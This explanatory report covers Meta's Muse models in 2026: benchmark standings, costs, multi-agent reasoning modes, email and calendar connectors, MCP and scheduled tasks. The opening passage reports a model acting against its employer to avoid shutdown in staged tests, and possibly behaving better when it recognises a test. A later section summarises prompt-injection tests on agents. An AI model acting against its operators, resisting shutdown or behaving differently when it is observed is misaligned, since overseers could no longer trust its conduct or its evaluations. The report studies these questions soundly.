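The next version made the conduct results harder to interpret. Agentic Misalignment is a set of staged scenarios in which a model can act against its employer, for example to avoid a shutdown. The April model misbehaved in 47.7% of them. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives 1.1% for its successor, close to the results of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Over the same three months, the score on a Google DeepMind test of how well a model understands its own situation rose from 29.3 to 55.1. The new model may behave much better, but it was also better equipped to recognise a staged scenario, and the two scores are not enough to tell which explains the drop in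 misbehaviour.

### Muse Spark 1.1 to 1.3

Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta released on 9 July, scored 51 on the Intelligence Index. The April model scored 43 on the same version of the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). Its earlier score of 52 dates from before June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a version with more tasks for agents. A later estimate, in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, puts the April model at 31. Because scores depend so much on the version of the index, it is safer to look at how far Meta was behind the best model on the same version.

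In July the gap was nine points, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. Fortune noted at the release that Meta had not compared Muse Spark 1.1 with its rivals' newest models. In Meta's own report, Muse Spark 1.1 had nearly caught up with older rivals on Cybench, scoring 92.9% against 95.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 100% for GPT-5.5. It was still about 20 points behind both on CyberGym. On CyScenarioBench, which is harder still, it succeeded in 0.5% of its attempts, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5.5.

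Muse Spark 1.1 also improved at programming, scoring 71.3 on Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Index, up from about 59 for the April model, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.4 and Claude Fable 5 scored 76.5.

Meta's clearest lead that month was in tool use, which is important for an assistant meant to handle email and calendars. Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first on two public leaderboards, MCP Atlas and JobBench, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. The MCP Atlas result is less independent than it seems, because Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard.

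The new model also guessed less. AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge, and a model can decline to answer but loses points for wrong answers. Muse Spark 1.1 attempted 82% of the questions, down from its predecessor's 95%, and its share of correct answers among all the questions fell from 45% to 41%. Its hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis defines as how often a model answers wrongly when it does not know the right answer, fell from 73% to 38%. Its overall score rose by 14 points because it gave fewer wrong answers, which is an improvement for people who ask about unfamiliar subjects.

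Muse Spark 1.2 followed in August. That month Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a more capable model for checking answers, and Muse Spark 1.2's score on the index rose by 2.7 points, the largest increase of any model, although Meta had not changed the model. A lead of one or two points on the index therefore means little.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) announced in its headline that Meta had reached the frontier, the level of the best models available. The version on general sale scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A second version, "max", which reasons for longer and was open only to Meta's partners, scored 62, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66. Most of the improvement came from agent tasks, where Meta had been weakest in April. The "max" version had the highest score of any model on a simulation of customer service at a bank,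 though it used 28% more reasoning on that test than the version on general sale.

This was the best independent support yet for the claim that Meta was catching up. In five months it had gone from fourth place, with clear weaknesses, to within four points of the leader.

### Muse Wonder and the new index

The index changed three times in the next eight weeks. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with private questions, which developers cannot train their models on, "to prevent gaming". Later that month the company replaced the banking simulation, on which Muse Spark 1.3 had come first, with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office workflows in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and other applications. According to the newsletter The Code, Muse Spark 1.3 then fell 14 points to 48. Claude Fable 5.1 fell 13 points to 53, so the gap between them grew by only one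 point.

Meta introduced two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes both as "frontier" models with state-of-the-art results on personal and professional tasks for agents. Developers could use Muse Wonder through Meta's API, but only subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, could use Muse Wonder Full. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported a score of 56 for Muse Wonder Full. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and GPT-6 Astra was three points behind Muse Wonder Full.

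Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, with nine tests in four equally weighted groups:

- Knowledge work includes long office projects, the simulated workflows and questions about long PDF files.
- Programming includes FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model changes real open-source software and passes only if a maintainer would accept the change.
- The science tests cover research tasks at the command line and research-level physics.
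- The general tests cover academic questions and factual knowledge, with credit for declining to guess.

Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index.

| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 (Claude Fable 5) | 9 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 62 | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4 |
| September, revised index | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 48 | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) | 5 |
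| October, before version 5 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 2 |
| November, version 5 | Muse Wonder (max) | 44 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 21 |

The last row uses Muse Wonder's score from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) and Fable 5.2's score from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Claude Opus 5.5 led when version 5 came out, again with 58, so Muse Wonder was 14 points behind the model Meta had to beat in October. The other seven points of the gap come from Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 in November.

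Muse Wonder is also not Meta's strongest model. Artificial Analysis tested Muse Wonder Full for version 5 but did not give its overall score in the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 50. If the ranking included Muse Wonder Full, the model scored at most 50, which would leave Meta at least 15 points behind Fable 5.2.

#### Why the gap grew

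Better rivals explain only part of the change, because the gap also grew between models already on the market. In September, GPT-6 Astra was 5 points ahead of Muse Spark 1.3. On version 5, GPT-6 Astra scores 57, while Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* now lists Meta's model at 37. The gap between the two models grew to 20 points because the tests changed.

One possible reason is that Meta's models had done well on the old tests partly because Meta had trained them for tasks of that kind. People in the field call this "benchmaxxing", and Meta discussed the complaint when it introduced Muse Wonder. It compared tasks it had focused on in post-training with tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the second group than the pattern of Muse Spark 1.3 would predict, which implies that Muse Spark 1.3 carried over less of its skill to new tasks than the newer model did. Meta chose the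 tasks in both groups, so the comparison needs outside confirmation.

The other reason is that version 5 contains more of the long technical work that Muse Spark had been weak at since April. On the new science tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 63%, and scores dropped quickly below the leaders. Artificial Analysis found a similar effect for open-weight models, which went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Because other companies' models also fell further behind, Meta's drop doesn't prove that it had trained on the test questions. The evidence fits a simpler explanation, that Anthropic and OpenAI were further ahead on difficult work than the old index could measure.

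Meta's claim to have reached the frontier was reasonable in early September and on the index of early October, but on version 5 it holds only for particular tasks. Three of the tests cover knowledge work, the area closest to the "professional" tasks in Meta's announcement. Muse Wonder Full had the best score of any model on one of them, questions about long PDF files, fully answering 33%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led on long office projects, and Gemini 4 Argon led on simulated workflows with 78%, about ten points ahead of Muse Wonder.

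### Cost per task

Meta's models were competitive on price for longer than on overall performance. Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task by dividing the total cost of running its index by the number of tasks. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 cost about $0.26 per task, compared with $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Both Claude models scored higher, but a business with many simple jobs might not need the better performance. In September, the public version of Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task, less than any other model with a score of 59 or more.

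Muse Wonder does not have this advantage. It costs $6.95 per task on version 5, whose longer tasks make every model more expensive to run. Claude Fable 5.2 costs almost four times as much, at $26.54, and averages 44 minutes per task. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55, 11 points more than Muse Wonder, and costs $1.27 per task, less than a fifth as much. On these figures, a developer would have little reason to choose Muse Wonder for general work.

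All these scores for version 5 come from the highest effort settings, at which models reason longest. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs about a tenth as much. People who use a chatbot's quick mode can expect performance closer to the lower score, whichever company made the model.

Muse Ember, the small model that Meta released by 9 November, is much better value. It scores 36 at $0.14 per task, about a fiftieth of the cost of Muse Wonder. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, has the same score but costs $0.41 per task. On the simulated office workflows, Ember completes 68.1% of tasks, level with both Muse Wonder and GPT-6 Astra. This result is probably more relevant than the overall index for an assistant that files emails and updates calendars.

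Ember's programming results are mixed. It beats Haiku 5.5 on command-line tasks, scoring 40.9% to 32.8%, but trails it on FrontierCode, 27.2% to 34.9%. Its main weakness is factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis found that it answers only 21.1% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and declines to answer 64%. Declining so often keeps its hallucination rate to 17.4%, half that of Haiku 5.5.

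## Response modes: Fast, Thinking and Big Brain

An effort selector lets a user choose how much work a model does on a question before answering. In February 2026, Meta AI's selector had two settings, Fast and Thinking. By the April release, Fast had become Instant, and that month Meta began adding a third setting, Contemplating, in which several agents work on the same question. Contemplating resembles Big Brain in design, a mode that TestingCatalog had found only as a trace in the code.

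### What an effort selector changes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A higher effort setting lets a reasoning model write more tokens of reasoning before its answer. Each token takes time and computing power, so the user waits longer and the answer costs more.

According to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, developers paid $4.25 per million output tokens for Muse Spark 1.1 in July. At that price, a 500-token answer costs about a fifth of a cent. If reasoning tokens count as output, as they usually do, 10,000 tokens of reasoning raise the cost to about 4.5 cents. At 100 tokens per second, the wait grows from 5 seconds to 105. The model was free in the Meta AI app, so Meta paid for the extra reasoning there.

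The Engadget article *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026) says Thinking takes "an extra few moments", which is probably right for everyday questions, but harder ones take longer. Vals AI, a company that tests models, recorded an average delay of 4 minutes and 24 seconds for Muse Spark.

Longer reasoning helps most with multi-step problems, such as those in mathematics and programming. It helps less when the answer depends on a fact the model never learned. In Meta's October comparison of Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full, both models' scores rose with reasoning effort, including on tasks Meta had not targeted in post-training. But the last increase in effort may add little, since the "max" version of Muse Spark 1.3 scored only one point above the version on general sale.

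Meta also trained Muse Spark to keep its reasoning short. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, Meta rewarded correct answers and penalized thinking time. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer. The penalty then led it to solve the same problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls thought compression. After that, its reasoning grew longer again and its results improved further.

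The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* gives some independent support for this. Muse Spark used 58 million output tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. But Gemini 3.1 Pro used 57 million and scored five points higher, so Meta was not alone in making reasoning token-efficient.

A selector can also change which model answers. Llama 4, which still powered Meta AI in early April, was not a reasoning model, so it is unclear what Thinking did in February. Meta may have instructed Llama 4 to write out its steps, or sent questions asked in Thinking mode to another model. In July, Handy AI listed Muse Spark 1.1 as available in the app's Thinking mode, so Instant may have used a different version.

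### Big Brain and parallel attempts

TestingCatalog interpreted Big Brain as a mode that would run several agents in parallel and return the best answer. The site said this could be a meaningful addition if Avocado turned out to be a good model.

Agents working in parallel can use more computing power without making the user wait as long as they would for one agent to do the same work in sequence. *AI-Powered Phones Get Proactive, Robot Antelope Joins Herd*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter from August 2025, recommended parallel work for this reason. The difficulty is combining several attempts into one good answer.

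Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly in 40% of its attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.6^8, or about 1.7%, so at least one is right about 98% of the time. Researchers call the 98% figure pass@8.

But the user sees only one answer. If the system picks one of the eight at random, that answer is still right only 40% of the time. To reach 98%, the system has to pick a right answer whenever there is one.

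A weak selector loses much of the gain. For example, a checker might approve 90% of right answers but also 30% of wrong ones, and the system might then pick an approved answer at random. If 40 of 100 attempts were right, the checker would approve 36 of them, along with 18 of the 60 wrong ones. The user would therefore get a right answer about 67% of the time. Making sixteen attempts would barely change this, because more wrong answers would pass the check along with more right ones.

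Correlated errors reduce the gain further. Copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge, so they tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose the model is right in 80% of its attempts on half the questions and never right on the other half. It still averages 40%, but eight attempts now include a right answer for only about 50% of the questions, so even a perfect selector could not score higher than that.

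#### Voting and combining

Voting doesn't need a checker, because the system returns the most common answer. It works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. In the example with eight independent attempts, if every wrong answer is different, two matching right answers are enough to win, and voting is right about 90% of the time. If there is only one possible wrong answer, as in a yes-or-no question, wrong votes usually outnumber right ones, and voting is right only 29% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. Voting also requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so it doesn't suit tasks like travel planning, where two plans will almost never be identical.

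A system can instead combine the attempts by having a model read them all and write a new answer. If one attempt gets the first half of a proof right and another gets the second half right, the combined answer can be right even though neither attempt was. But the model can also discard a right answer or copy a mistake that appears in several attempts. So 98% is not an upper limit for combining, and no simple formula gives its success rate.

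Unlike all of these methods, dividing up a task gives each subagent a different part, as in Meta's example of the family trip to Florida. One subagent's mistakes can therefore spoil the whole result. If three subagents each have an independent 90% chance of doing their part correctly, all three succeed 73% of the time.

### Contemplating

According to TestingCatalog's *Meta started rolling out Contemplating mode for Meta AI* (2026), some users could select Contemplating for free by 14 April, with up to 16 agents working on a single question. Meta's safety report on the mode is dated 3 June, seven weeks later.

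Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* lists three stages: solution generation, iterative self-refinement and aggregation. The agents write solutions in parallel and revise them over several rounds, and the system then produces one final answer. "Aggregation" could include a vote, but TestingCatalog said the agents' answers were synthesised into a single response, which is closer to combining them.

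Meta reported that several agents outperformed a single agent that thought for longer, with a similar delay. Running several agents still takes a lot of computing power. At the July price for Muse Spark 1.1, sixteen agents that each wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning would cost 68 cents, not counting any revision.

#### Gains over ordinary Muse Spark

Meta's main result for Contemplating was 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions. VentureBeat gives Meta's scores for ordinary Muse Spark as 42.8% without tools and 50.4% with them. The Decoder reports 50.2% for Contemplating without tools, so the 58% was almost certainly with tools. If so, Contemplating scored seven to eight points higher than ordinary Muse Spark, both with and without tools. Comparing 58% with 42.8% would make the gain look twice as large.

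The gains were mostly smaller in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which concentrates on knowledge and behaviour relevant to safety.

| Test | Task | Muse Spark | Contemplating | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find and correct errors in laboratory instructions | 87.3 | 93.7 | +6.4 |
| HPCT | Answer practical questions about human pathogens | 55.7 | 60.9 | +5.2 |
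| VCT | Solve problems in virology experiments | 49.7 | 51.9 | +2.2 |
| WMDP-Bio | Answer questions on biology with possible dangerous uses | 88.4 | 90.3 | +1.9 |
| WMDP-Chem | The same for chemistry | 85.6 | 87.2 | +1.6 |
| WMDP-Cyber | The same for hacking | 89.8 | 91.1 | +1.3 |
| MBCT | Solve problems in molecular biology work | 54.4 | 52.0 | −2.4 |
| MASK | Stay honest under pressure to say something false | 89.1 | 82.5 | −6.6 |

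Meta concluded that the mode showed "consistent improvement" on its biology and chemistry tests, but the MBCT score fell. That drop and the smaller gains may be due to chance. ProtocolQA shows the clearest improvement, but its score covers only the questions a model attempts, so skipping more of the difficult ones can raise it.

The fall on MASK is not good evidence that using several agents makes a model less honest, because the scores for Contemplating and the ordinary model came from different setups. Meta tested Contemplating inside Meta AI, where the assistant's hidden instructions can affect its answers, and suggested this as a possible cause of the fall.

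#### When separate attempts did better

Meta also compared a parallel system similar to Contemplating with repeated independent attempts by ordinary Muse Spark. It tested both methods on some of its hardest hacking exercises, with budgets from $10 to $500 per exercise. Repeated attempts succeeded more often at every budget.

A likely reason is that these exercises are easy to check. The model has to find a hidden piece of text, so software can recognise success immediately, without a vote or synthesis. Money is then better spent on more attempts than on revising and combining answers. More attempts may not work best on a medical question or a travel plan, where no program can reliably pick out the best answer.

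### Grok Heavy and Gemini Deep Think

TestingCatalog compared both Big Brain and Contemplating with Grok Heavy. It described Grok Heavy in February as selecting the best of several outputs, and in April as using a pool of 16 specialised agents working in parallel. Meta's descriptions of Contemplating don't mention specialised agents. Such agents might be less likely to repeat each other's mistakes, which would make parallel work more useful, but neither description includes a test of this. The practical difference in April was price, as TestingCatalog reported that Grok Heavy required a subscription of roughly $30 a month or X Premium+.

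Gemini Deep Think seems closer to Contemplating. Google has described Deep Think as generating many ideas in parallel and revising or combining them before it answers. Meta named it as a competitor and compared the two on the research questions from *FrontierScience* (2026), which are open-ended and marked on a 10-point scheme written by experts. iClarified's *Meta Introduces 'Muse Spark' Next-Gen AI With Contemplating Mode* (2026) reports scores of 38.3% for Contemplating, 36.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 23.3% for Gemini 3.1 Deep Think.

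The lead over GPT-5.4 Pro is too small to mean much. The lead over Deep Think is large, but Meta used one Deep Think answer per question, taken from Google's website, while it averaged eight for its own mode. Averaging doesn't raise the expected score, but it reduces the effect of luck. The comparison also can't show which design is better, because the two modes use different models.

### Did Big Brain become Contemplating?

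The link between Big Brain and Contemplating is an inference. Both involve parallel agents, and TestingCatalog compared both with Grok Heavy. However, TestingCatalog did not mention Big Brain in its April article on Contemplating or in its lists of Meta AI's internal modes from 29 March and 2 April.

Meta may have renamed Big Brain to Contemplating, or it may have built Contemplating separately and left an old name in the code. The second is plausible because Meta had planned something similar for its Llama models in 2025. TestingCatalog also understood Big Brain to select one answer, whereas Contemplating appears to combine several, but TestingCatalog was interpreting a name and could easily have got that detail wrong.

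## Connectors for email and calendars, and the Model Context Protocol

A connector lets an assistant read from or act in another service, such as Gmail. Some Meta AI users saw a prompt to connect their email and calendars in February 2026, but Meta did not announce the feature until 24 July, and then only for selected countries. TestingCatalog inferred that the prompt relied on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but Meta does not appear to have confirmed this. Meta uses MCP elsewhere, mainly to let other companies' assistants work with its advertising and developer services.

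### One request, step by step

An assistant asked to "move my Thursday meeting and tell the others" first needs access to the user's calendar. Large services usually provide this access through OAuth, a standard that lets people give one program limited access to their account in another without sharing their password.

The person selects the calendar in the assistant's settings, which opens the calendar company's own sign-in page. After signing in, they see the permissions the assistant is requesting, such as reading or changing events, and approve or refuse. If they approve, the assistant's software receives a token, a string of characters that it attaches to later requests as proof of permission. Auth0, a company that sells sign-in software, points out that a token for reading calendar events can't be used to send emails, and that a stolen token expires. The assistant's software can usually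 obtain a new token without another sign-in until the person withdraws access.

Moving the meeting requires permission to change events, and telling the guests may require permission to send email. Many calendar services can notify guests automatically, so the calendar permission is enough. If the user has granted only read access, the assistant can find the meeting, but the service will reject the change.

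The software also gives the model a list of tools, with a name, a description and the required information for each. The rest of the job could then go like this:

1. The model issues a tool call for Thursday's events. The software attaches the token and sends the request to the calendar service.
2. The service returns the events. If there are two meetings that day, or no obvious new time, the model should ask the person which one they mean or when to hold it.
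3. The model issues a second tool call, which moves the meeting to Friday at ten.
4. The service confirms the change, and the software adds the confirmation to the text that the model is working from.
5. The model writes a message to the other guests and issues a third tool call to send it. Many assistants ask the person to approve the message first.
6. The model reports the result to the person.

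The surrounding software attaches the token, so the model never needs access to it. Each tool call is separate, so if the email fails after the meeting has moved, nothing automatically moves the meeting back. The assistant then has to report that the guests don't know about the new time.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the problem MCP was meant to solve: without a connection, the user has to carry out the model's suggestions by hand, and the model can't see the results, so it may continue from a wrong guess.

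The current version of the standard dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of software:

- The host is the application that the person uses. It manages permissions and keeps the full conversation.
- A client is a component inside the host that communicates with exactly one server.
- A server offers data and functions from a particular service. It can run on the person's own computer or on the internet.

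In the example, the assistant is the host, with one client for a calendar server and another for an email server. The email server receives the guests' addresses and the message, but should not have access to the whole conversation or the calendar server. This limits how much a badly built or malicious server can collect, if the host's developers enforce the separation.

Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions the model can run, such as moving an event. Resources are data, such as this week's calendar, and prompts are templates, such as one for planning a week. According to *Atlas survey* (2026), the model controls the use of tools, the application controls resources and the user controls prompts.

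In the current version, the tool call that moves the meeting could look like this, with a made-up tool and meeting:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "move_event",
    "arguments": {
      "event_id": "budget-review",
      "new_start": "2026-12-11T10:00"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
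      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the format, JSON-RPC, which programs use to ask other programs to run a function. The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. `tools/call` is the instruction to run a tool, and the next lines give the tool's name and inputs. `_meta` contains the MCP version and the client's optional abilities, but this client has none. For a server on the internet, the client sends the token outside this message, in the header of the web request.

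Until July, a client and server began each connection by agreeing on a protocol version and a set of features. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of this exchange and of sessions, which had linked a series of requests. Each request now contains everything needed to interpret it, so a busy service can more easily spread requests across machines. If a server needs to track something between requests, such as an unfinished booking, it can issue an identifier for the model to include in later tool calls. Any MCP connection in Meta AI in February would have used an older version, most likely the one from November 2025.

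### How much code MCP saves

If developers connect M assistants to N services one pair at a time, they may need up to M × N pieces of code. With a shared protocol, each assistant needs one client component and each service needs one server, so the total is about M + N. For 5 assistants and 20 services, that is 25 pieces instead of 100. The Model Context Protocol specification names the Language Server Protocol as an inspiration. That standard did something similar for programming languages and code editors.

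MCP saves the most work when other people have already written the servers. In February, Meta AI's prompt listed four apps. Meta could have built four separate links, or five pieces of code with MCP: one client and four servers. MCP would have saved Meta work only if Google, Microsoft or another supplier already ran servers that Meta was willing to use. A short list of apps is therefore poor evidence that Meta used MCP.

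Even with a shared protocol, each service needs its own permissions. Two calendar servers may also offer tools with different names and requirements, and the model has to use both correctly.

### What the February prompt showed

TestingCatalog presented MCP only as its own interpretation of the prompt, but PhoneArena left out that qualification and wrote that Meta AI would use MCP once people had connected their apps.

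Meta had already connected its assistant to calendars on its smart glasses. About three weeks before Meta's Connect conference in September 2025, UploadVR's *Meta AI On Smart Glasses Can Now Access Your Calendar* reported that the assistant on Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses could read Google and Outlook calendars and add events to them. People linked a calendar under App Connections in the Meta AI phone app and could then ask, "Hey Meta, what time is my first meeting tomorrow?" One version of Meta's help page limits the feature to English speakers in the US, and another adds Canada.

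Both calendars in the February prompt were therefore already available to some owners of Meta's glasses. Only email and the offer to connect on the website were new. Meta may have reused the calendar code from the glasses, and UploadVR's account of that feature does not mention MCP.

Meta could also have adapted Manus's connectors for its own assistant, but no evidence shows that it did. According to TestingCatalog, Manus launched connectors for Gmail, Google Drive, Notion and other services on 24 December 2025, five days before the site reported Meta's purchase of the company.

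### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already offered

OpenAI introduced connectors to ChatGPT in 2025, first as a beta. Beebom's *ChatGPT Can Now Access Your Gmail and Record Meetings* lists Gmail, Google Calendar and Outlook Calendar among them. Plus subscribers could use them through Deep Research, a mode for long research tasks, and business customers could build MCP servers to connect their own data.

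On 12 August 2025 OpenAI began adding Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts connectors to ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Pro subscribers got them first, and other paying customers were due to follow within weeks, according to iThinkDifferent's *ChatGPT now connects to Gmail, Calendar and Contacts* (2025). BetaNews' *ChatGPT now integrates with Gmail, Google Calendar and Contacts* describes the connectors as part of GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released. Meta's prompt appeared six months later, and its announced feature more than eleven months later.

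Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gained the ability to search a user's Gmail in September 2023, and Google later added Calendar. Google owns both services, so it did not need an agreement with another company or a shared protocol to connect them. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) describes similar connections outside the Gemini app, linking AI Mode, the chatbot in Google Search, to apps such as YouTube Music.

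In April 2025, Anthropic announced Gmail and Google Calendar access for paying Claude users. Claude is the clearest example of connectors that run on MCP. Anthropic describes its current directory as a collection of reviewed MCP servers, and each entry has a "Verified" or "Community" label. Given how Claude's connectors work, TestingCatalog's guess about Meta AI was reasonable, but Gemini shows that a connection menu can look much the same to a user with or without MCP.

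### The conflict with Meta's April safety report

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, seems to contradict the February sighting. One section covers tests of attacks on agents, including prompt injection, where hidden instructions in an email or web page mislead the model. Most of these tests assumed that an attacker could use third-party tools the user had connected. Meta wrote that this assumption "does not apply to the current deployment setting" and called the results a baseline for future products.

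The calendar connection on the glasses does not necessarily contradict this statement. The report is about Muse Spark, which began to reach the glasses only on 12 May, so an older model was presumably handling calendar requests there in April.

The prompt on the website is harder to explain. Meta may have shown it to a small group of users before Muse Spark existed as a product and then withdrawn it. Meta's notes for the 21 April app update fit this explanation, because they list shopping, local recommendations, advanced reasoning and the ability to add documents, but no email or calendar connection. Meta also presented the connection as new in its July announcement.

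Alternatively, some people may have kept access to the connection, but with its powers so limited that Meta did not consider it relevant. The report refers to attackers who use connected tools to carry out malicious plans in several steps, and a read-only connector would be less useful to them. It seems more likely that Meta withdrew the connection, but the company has not explained what happened to the February prompt, so the conflict is unresolved.

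### The July release in Meta AI

On 24 July Meta announced that Meta AI could access Gmail and Google Calendar, according to Axios (2026). The assistant by then ran on Muse Spark 1.1 and could use calendar entries in a daily briefing. PYMNTS's *Meta Wants AI to Become Every Employee’s Coworker* quotes the company's summary: "Meta AI is starting to take action on your behalf".

Reuters' *Meta adds new task automation features to AI assistant* (2026) reported a rollout limited to "select markets", where people could use the features in the Meta AI app and on its website. Meta expected to add WhatsApp within weeks. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is upgrading its AI assistant to automate recurring tasks*, noted that Meta intended to include more countries. There is no sign of a later announcement that the connectors had reached all users.

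It is also unclear what happened to the two Outlook options, since Axios mentions only Google's services. The next known expansion came on 19 August, when Meta introduced a Mac app for Meta AI that could connect to Google Workspace and was aimed at influencers and small businesses, according to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026). Workspace is a set of office services that includes Gmail and Calendar.

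Even with a connector, Meta AI still trailed its rivals. Axios judged in July that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others could handle a wider range of tasks and work longer on their own.

### How the Muse agent connects to services

Meta built connectors for Muse, its separate agent, using each service's own API. According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), the company worked with each provider and then wrote a skill file for the connector, which gives the model detailed instructions on how to use the service well. The first connectors covered outside services and Meta's own apps, including Instagram and Facebook.

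To move the Thursday meeting, Muse would follow the instructions for the calendar and send requests to its API. The sign-in details stay in secure storage on the cloud computer where Muse runs, and Muse can use them without seeing them. Meta lets people choose how much access each connection gives, such as whether Muse may only read their email or also send it. People can also limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period, according to Axios.

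Muse can write a connector itself if the service has an API or a command-line program, which is operated through typed commands. A guide from Bland, whose software makes phone calls, shows how this works for a small service. The user asks Muse to connect Bland and enters an API key in a secure form. Muse can then place calls and read the transcripts. If the user has no key, Muse may be able to request one and collect it after the user opens a link, signs in and approves the request.

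Bland has an MCP server but recommends its ordinary API for Muse. Its guide lists three ways for Muse to reach a service: built-in connectors, APIs for which the user supplies credentials, and a web browser. It does not list MCP. Bland is an outside company, but its description fits Sheasha's account that Meta trained the model to use command-line programs and skill files.

Muse and MCP both reduce the work of building separate links. With MCP, many assistants share one server, while Muse can write the code for a missing link on demand, which makes small or unusual services easier to reach. However, a connector that an agent has just written has had no outside review, whereas Anthropic checks the MCP servers in its directory. An API key may also give broader access than an OAuth token that covers only calendar events.

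In September, Meta launched Muse Connectors, which lets developers apply to link their apps to Muse and may get those apps listed in its directory, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta expands Muse agent connections, launches Muse for Mac*. A new Mac version of Muse could also, with permission, find files or summarise messages and notes on the user's computer.

### Meta's own MCP servers

Meta uses MCP to offer services to other companies' assistants. Claude or ChatGPT is the host and Meta runs the server, the reverse of the arrangement TestingCatalog inferred in February. These servers are therefore not evidence that Meta AI reads Gmail through MCP.

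Meta made its first large release on 29 April, when it opened a beta of its Ads AI Connectors. PPC Land (2026) reported that these let Claude and ChatGPT manage campaigns in an advertiser's account, using live data. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it has an interest in making adverts easy to buy through any assistant.

On 30 June Meta added a server for programmers who build on its platforms. *Announcing Meta Social Technologies MCP* (Lieberman, 2026) describes how a programmer can paste an error message into a coding agent, which looks up Meta's documentation and known error patterns. The agent can also check whether an app is about to lose access to data because its owner has missed a deadline.

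Users sign in to these servers through OAuth, much as in the calendar example, and choose between Read and Manage permissions for each app, according to developer documentation from Meta (2026). The agent then retrieves the list of available tools. Meta claims that its tool descriptions minimise hallucination and failed tool calls, but gives no figures. In June, the supported clients were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Codex and Cursor. Meta AI's absence from the list doesn't rule out MCP support, because the list covers only products that Meta had tested with its own servers.

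Muse Code, Meta's programming tool, can probably use MCP servers. AppDeploy's *Deploy apps from Muse Code* explains how to connect the tool to AppDeploy's service through what appears to be an MCP server. Users had to supply an API key because Muse Code did not yet support the usual OAuth sign-in.

On 16 July Meta opened the advertising server to any developer with an app on its platform. Levitan and Patel (2026) explain in *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* that connecting an agent to Meta's adverts used to require custom code. An agent can now create, edit and delete campaigns, manage product catalogues and run tests that compare adverts.

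An agent's mistakes can cost an advertiser money, so Meta lets account owners set rules for what the agent may do. An agency can let an agent read results but not change budgets, campaigns or adverts. The agency can apply the same rules to many accounts at once, and it can start with read-only access or required approval and allow more later.

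## Tasks that run on a schedule

A scheduled task lets an assistant work and use its connectors while the person does something else. The unfinished Tasks menu from February 2026 was for setting up these tasks. Meta released recurring tasks in Meta AI in selected countries on 24 July, eighteen months after OpenAI added them to ChatGPT. Muse, Meta's separate agent, can also work in the background between conversations.

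### How a scheduled prompt works

A language model runs only when it receives a request, so scheduled tasks need ordinary software to start them. When someone asks for a news summary every day at seven in the morning, the service stores the instruction, the schedule and the user's account. A timer checks for tasks that are due and starts a new run of the model for each one.

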